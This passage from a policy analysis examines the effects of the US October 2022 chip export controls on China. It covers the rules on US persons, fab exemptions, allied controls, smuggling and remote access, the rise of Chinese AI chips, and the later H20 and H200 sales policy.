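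Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, told its American employees to stop work on research projects immediately, Gordon reports. Stopping was the safe choice because they could have needed a licence just to pass on foreign know-how for making a machine like those listed in 3B090, even though the rule on US persons mainly concerns fabs and does not mention research at toolmakers.

BIS expected these restrictions on US persons to produce few licence applications. It estimated five a year for US persons shipping foreign items to advanced fabs, and gave no figure for helping with shipments or servicing the items. Its estimates for the separate parts of the rule add up to 1,685, and its total was 1,700, so it cannot have expected many applications for servicing either. Gordon cites a report that the rule could affect hundreds of US citizens working as executives and professionals in China's chip industry.

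Both numbers can be right. If BIS presumes that it will refuse a license, most people will give up the work without applying, so the number of applications will stay low however many people stop. That makes the estimate a poor guide to the rule's effect. Kendler's assurance at the October briefing that the measures would have "the least possible impact on commercial activity" was hard to believe by the end of that week.

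### Whom the clarifications released

On October 28, BIS published clarifications that limited the rule on US persons to people who authorise shipments to advanced fabs, deliver the items or service them. Clerical and administrative staff could keep working, even if they arranged transport or prepared financial documents for a restricted shipment, unless there was evidence that they knew of a violation. The clarifications also excluded Americans whose work on developing or producing chips was not directly related to supplying or servicing particular items.

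An American could therefore probably have kept designing memory cells at YMTC, but an American executive there would have needed a licence to approve deliveries of foreign machines. The guidance came too late for many people, since YMTC had already asked its American employees to leave. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) repeated the guidance and noted that a separate rule that January had extended the controls to Macau, which the October rule had left out.

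American engineers at European toolmakers had to wait another year for an exclusion from the US-persons rule. *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), a summary of the revised rules by the law firm Morgan Lewis, mentions new exclusions from both that rule and the fab control. One exclusion released Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country, unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake. It did not cover Americans employed by Chinese fabs. BIS gave up little, since European toolmakers could already have sent someone who wasn't American, and the Dutch and Japanese governments had by then adopted their own controls.

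### Foreign-owned fabs

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan had fabs in China. Within a week of the rule, Gordon reported that the US government had exempted the three companies for a year. BIS confirmed only that it had issued authorisations "in limited circumstance" to allow continued operations, and did not name the companies. TSMC's authorisation let it keep ordering American equipment to expand in China, according to Thubron. The China Project called a year "not much of a reprieve" for companies that plan their technology five to ten years ahead.

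At the October briefing, Kendler was asked whether foreign-owned fabs in China could become validated end users, a status that lets suppliers ship certain items to an approved site without a separate licence each time. Kendler said that companies from several partner countries already had this status in China, and that case-by-case review should otherwise be enough. But in 2023 BIS exempted some foreign-owned fabs from certain controls, and Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants later received American equipment as validated end users.

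The second Trump administration called this a "Biden-era loophole" and ended it. The Congressional Research Service says the two companies' plants lost their status on December 31, 2025. The government replaced it with annual licences that limit quantities, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), so the companies again needed permission each year.

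SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's NAND fab in the Chinese city of Dalian for $9 billion, and took control of it shortly before the October rule. In 2026 it sought licences to equip empty space there. It argued that the extra production would help pay for two plants in New York, in which its subsidiary Solidigm planned to invest about $45 billion. Commerce Department officials liked the New York plan but did not want more American tools used to expand or upgrade fabs in China, and they held up the licences. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that Solidigm had scrapped the New York plants by early December.

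## How did companies, governments and analysts react, and were they right?

The American toolmakers that withdrew staff from Chinese fabs in October 2022 also had to tell investors how much the rule would reduce their sales. On October 12, Applied Materials said the rule would reduce that quarter's sales by about $400 million, around 6 percent of its earlier forecast. A week later, Lam Research estimated that it would lose up to $2.5 billion of sales in 2023, The China Project reported. Lam's sales in 2022 were about $19 billion.

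Chinese fabs could no longer buy the two companies' tools for advanced chips, but they bought far more of their tools for older kinds, which made up for much of the loss. In the quarter ending in September 2023, China provided 48 percent of Lam's revenue, partly because memory makers elsewhere had cut their spending. Allen (2025) argued in testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, that the controls had changed which tools China bought but probably not how fast its overall demand grew.

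The Semiconductor Industry Association did not oppose the rule. On the day it came out, the association said it understood the security goal and asked the government to apply the controls narrowly and together with other countries. China opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on December 12, accusing the United States of using national security as a cover for protectionism. Washington replied that the WTO should not judge security measures. China had little chance of forcing a change because the WTO's appeals body had not functioned since 2019, so the United States could leave the case unresolved by appealing if it lost.

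### Did the four restrictions close every route?

Gregory Allen made the boldest forecast, in his CSIS analysis a few days after the rule. He described four linked restrictions, each of which blocked a way around the one before:

- Chinese companies could not buy the best AI chips.
- They could not design their own with American software and have a foreign fab make them.
- Chinese fabs could not buy the American machines needed to make such chips at home.
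- Chinese toolmakers could not buy the American parts needed to build those machines.

Allen thought the only remaining option was to design chips with pirated software and make them in China on older equipment, and he expected the restrictions on machines and parts to block that too. A month later, in Allen (2022), *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China*, he called the loss of American equipment, updates and advice "the equivalent of a technological death sentence" for China's most advanced fabs.

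Chinese chipmakers survived the controls. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, two generations beyond the 14 nm production line that Allen thought the United States was trying to shut down. This should not have been a complete surprise, since The China Project had pointed out in 2022 that SMIC had already reached 7 nm with equipment it owned.

The other routes did not close completely either. Nvidia was selling the A800 within weeks. The restriction on foreign fabs had an immediate effect, as TSMC suspended production for Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, that October. But in 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside. An older US rule had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020, but TSMC had made the chip for another Chinese customer, and a fab that relies on what customers tell it is easy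 to deceive.

Allen was closer to right about how far China could go. By his 2025 testimony, SMIC had been stuck at 7 nm for years. The October rule only partly explains this. To go much further, SMIC would need an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints finer patterns than older machines can. It ordered one in April 2018, but the first Trump administration blocked the delivery. The 2022 rule made it harder for SMIC to maintain and add to its existing equipment.

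Chinese companies now make AI chips, but too few to meet demand. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 960, is due for commercial release in 2027 and that the company still trails Nvidia's best. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei has brought the training version forward by three quarters but admits that supply cannot keep up. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's article on TMTPost, describes 15 Chinese AI chip companies competing for the same production lines, with Huawei taking 43 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity and its rival Cambricon 11 percent.

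This shortage affects China's computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent, though its data covered only a fraction of the machines. Chinese executives describe the same problem. Allen quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said the lack of chips and computing power was the most severe difficulty.

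Both men spoke after BIS tightened the rule in October 2023, and Wang spoke after a further restriction in April 2025 as well. In the first year of the controls, their companies could still buy the H800. Allen also cites Liang as saying that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power for the same results, and attributes this to their use of H800s. That difference seems too large to attribute to the H800's slower link between chips.

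### Did lost American sales fund Chinese rivals?

Critics of the August 2022 letters had argued that the United States was about to create competitors to its own chip companies. Chinese chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and without customers they could not afford to catch up. Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, according to a brokerage estimate that CSIS quotes. A ban would give Nvidia's customers a reason to leave CUDA, its software platform, even though they had written their programs for it and would have to redo a lot of difficult work.

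Allen accepted the reasoning but thought it applied only to the letters. The October rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, so a Chinese designer with plenty of customers might still find no fab able to make a competitive chip.

The critics were right that Chinese customers would move to domestic suppliers. By June 2026, Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese suppliers to end up with nearly the share that Nvidia once had. Allen was also right that the fabs would limit what the new money could buy.

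The 2022 rule as BIS first wrote it can have caused very little of this shift, because buyers had no strong reason to leave Nvidia while the A800 and H800 were on sale. Their incentive to switch grew after October 2023 and became much stronger in 2025, when the US government restricted another Nvidia chip and the Chinese government began telling companies not to buy from Nvidia at all.

It is harder to say whether China would have built its own industry anyway. In his 2025 testimony, Allen pointed to solar cells and electric cars, where China came to lead without American export controls. He also cited the memory maker YMTC, which in 2019 put more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff to work on replacing American technology, although no significant controls applied to it at the time. But YMTC was reacting to US action against the telecoms company ZTE the year before, so the example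 also shows that controls on one Chinese company can prompt another to replace American technology. Allen grants that the controls increased China's desire for independence, but denies that this desire was enough to speed up its progress towards it.

He also argues that selling China nuclear submarines would not keep it from building its own, because China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its shipyards. This is a good argument about the Chinese government, but submarines have no equivalent of CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that makes it hard for customers to switch to other chips. In 2022 China's internet companies were voluntarily choosing Nvidia over Chinese suppliers, and every such purchase made it harder for Beijing to establish a domestic alternative.

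### Did the allies follow?

The October controls were American, but Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the best chipmaking machines. If their governments did nothing, these companies could take the business that Applied Materials and Lam had lost. They might also redesign their products to remove American parts and escape the rule. The China Project wrote that the prospects of winning over Japan and the Netherlands "appear dim", and predicted that foreign suppliers would find ways around some of the controls.

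Even Allen thought it was a major risk for the United States to act alone. His example was Britain's 1946 sale to the Soviet Union of 25 jet engines and a licence to make more. The Soviets promised to use the engines only in civilian aircraft, then copied the design for the MiG-15 fighter. The episode helped persuade the Western allies to set up joint export controls.

Those who doubted that Japan and the Netherlands would also restrict exports were wrong. Both countries reached an understanding with the United States in January 2023. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls from July 23, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for some of ASML's older-generation lithography machines on September 1.

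Chinese fabs therefore had nine to eleven months to stock up, and even afterwards the Dutch and Japanese rules did not match the American ones. In October 2025 the US House of Representatives' select committee on China reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024. It found that Dutch and Japanese companies were selling to some Chinese customers that American companies could not supply. The controls did leak, but there is much less evidence that foreign toolmakers redesigned their machines to remove American parts, perhaps because their own governments' controls would still have restricted their sales.

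### Stockpiles, smuggling and efficiency

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued that chip controls were futile because Chinese companies would stockpile chips, rent them or obtain them illegally, and make up for any remaining shortage with better software. The evidence came mainly from Tencent. The published code for one of its image models mentions A100s, and a research team linked to Tencent reported using eight H100s.

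This is weak evidence of large-scale evasion. Anyone in China could buy an A100 legally until the summer of 2022, and eight H100s fill only one server. Gupta and colleagues' example of efficiency is stronger. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a leading open model of late 2024, on Nvidia's H20. They say the H20 has three quarters of the H100's performance, but by Nvidia's specifications it has only about 15 percent of the H100's 16-bit computing speed, though it has more memory. The lower speed makes Tencent's result more impressive, but it probably also made the training more expensive. The 2022 rule would also have allowed the H20, since its computing score is about half the threshold.

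Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first such admission about China. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

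There is no good public count of smuggled chips. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) mentions a black market worth $1 billion. Allen puts the price of a leading AI chip at $25,000 to $60,000, so $1 billion would buy about 17,000 to 40,000 chips, or fewer if smugglers charge extra. That is far more than DeepSeek used to train V3, but far fewer than the largest American cluster had in March 2025, which was more than 200,000.

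Chinese developers can also use restricted chips without bringing them into China. In his opening statement at the hearing, the committee's chairman cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The 2022 rule allowed this. Allen warned at the time that a Chinese company's data centre in a country such as India could buy whatever chips it liked, and might order 10 percent extra to smuggle into China. BIS restricted such purchases in October 2023, but a Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign owner.

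There is now broader evidence on efficiency than Tencent's. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers copied public code for language models to work on it. Around major US policy events, the weekly number of copies rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power after the 2022 controls. The timing fits the sceptics' prediction but does not prove that the controls caused these changes. The release of ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October rule also gave developers everywhere a new reason to work on language models and to make them cheaper to run.

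By one measure, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (one whose weights can be downloaded), was about three months behind closed models in December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the first public closed model to match Kimi's score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days before December 3. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models since January 2026.

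The gap may be wider on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. American companies also have better, unreleased models. Still, anyone who expected the controls to keep Chinese models years behind was wrong. The chip shortage may do more to limit how many customers a company can serve and how many new ideas it can try, since it can put most of its chips into one excellent model and have too few left for either. Wang's complaint at Tencent was about AI use across China, which he expected to fall further behind America's if the controls tightened.

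### The argument about dependence returns

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, and in July it reversed the decision after Huang lobbied the president. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The official in charge of export controls was now making the argument that critics had made in 2022. Chinese officials reacted badly to the remark. According to Phenomenal World, they soon told developers not to buy H20s, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

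In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now decides case by case, where it used to presume denial, if a chip has a computing score below 21,000 and exchanges data with its own memory at less than 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, even though it calculates as fast as the H100. The rule comes with a number of conditions:

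- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Exports must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- China and Macau together may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its customers for unauthorised remote use, and the applicant must list remote users linked to China and seven other places.

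BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Nvidia had been selling the H200's successors for more than a year by then, so the policy allows China to buy American chips about a generation old. This amounts to a return to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

US approval of H200 exports to China led to few sales at first. The US approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance, but in July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing was increasingly the obstacle, because it was issuing import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips,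 most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In late August the H200 made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue (Caixin, *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%*, 2026), and Nvidia was forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026).

Sales then picked up and stopped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in the quarter ending October 25, but on November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had ended and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. (Even at $25,000 each, those would be worth $15 billion, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them as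 sales to China.)

Lutnick's plan depended on Beijing's cooperation, which it did not get. Allen had told the Senate that no American policy would persuade China to stop trying to replace American chips, and the H200's reception supports him. That reception is weaker evidence on whether the critics were right in 2022, because Chinese companies were then still buying nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia and their government allowed it.
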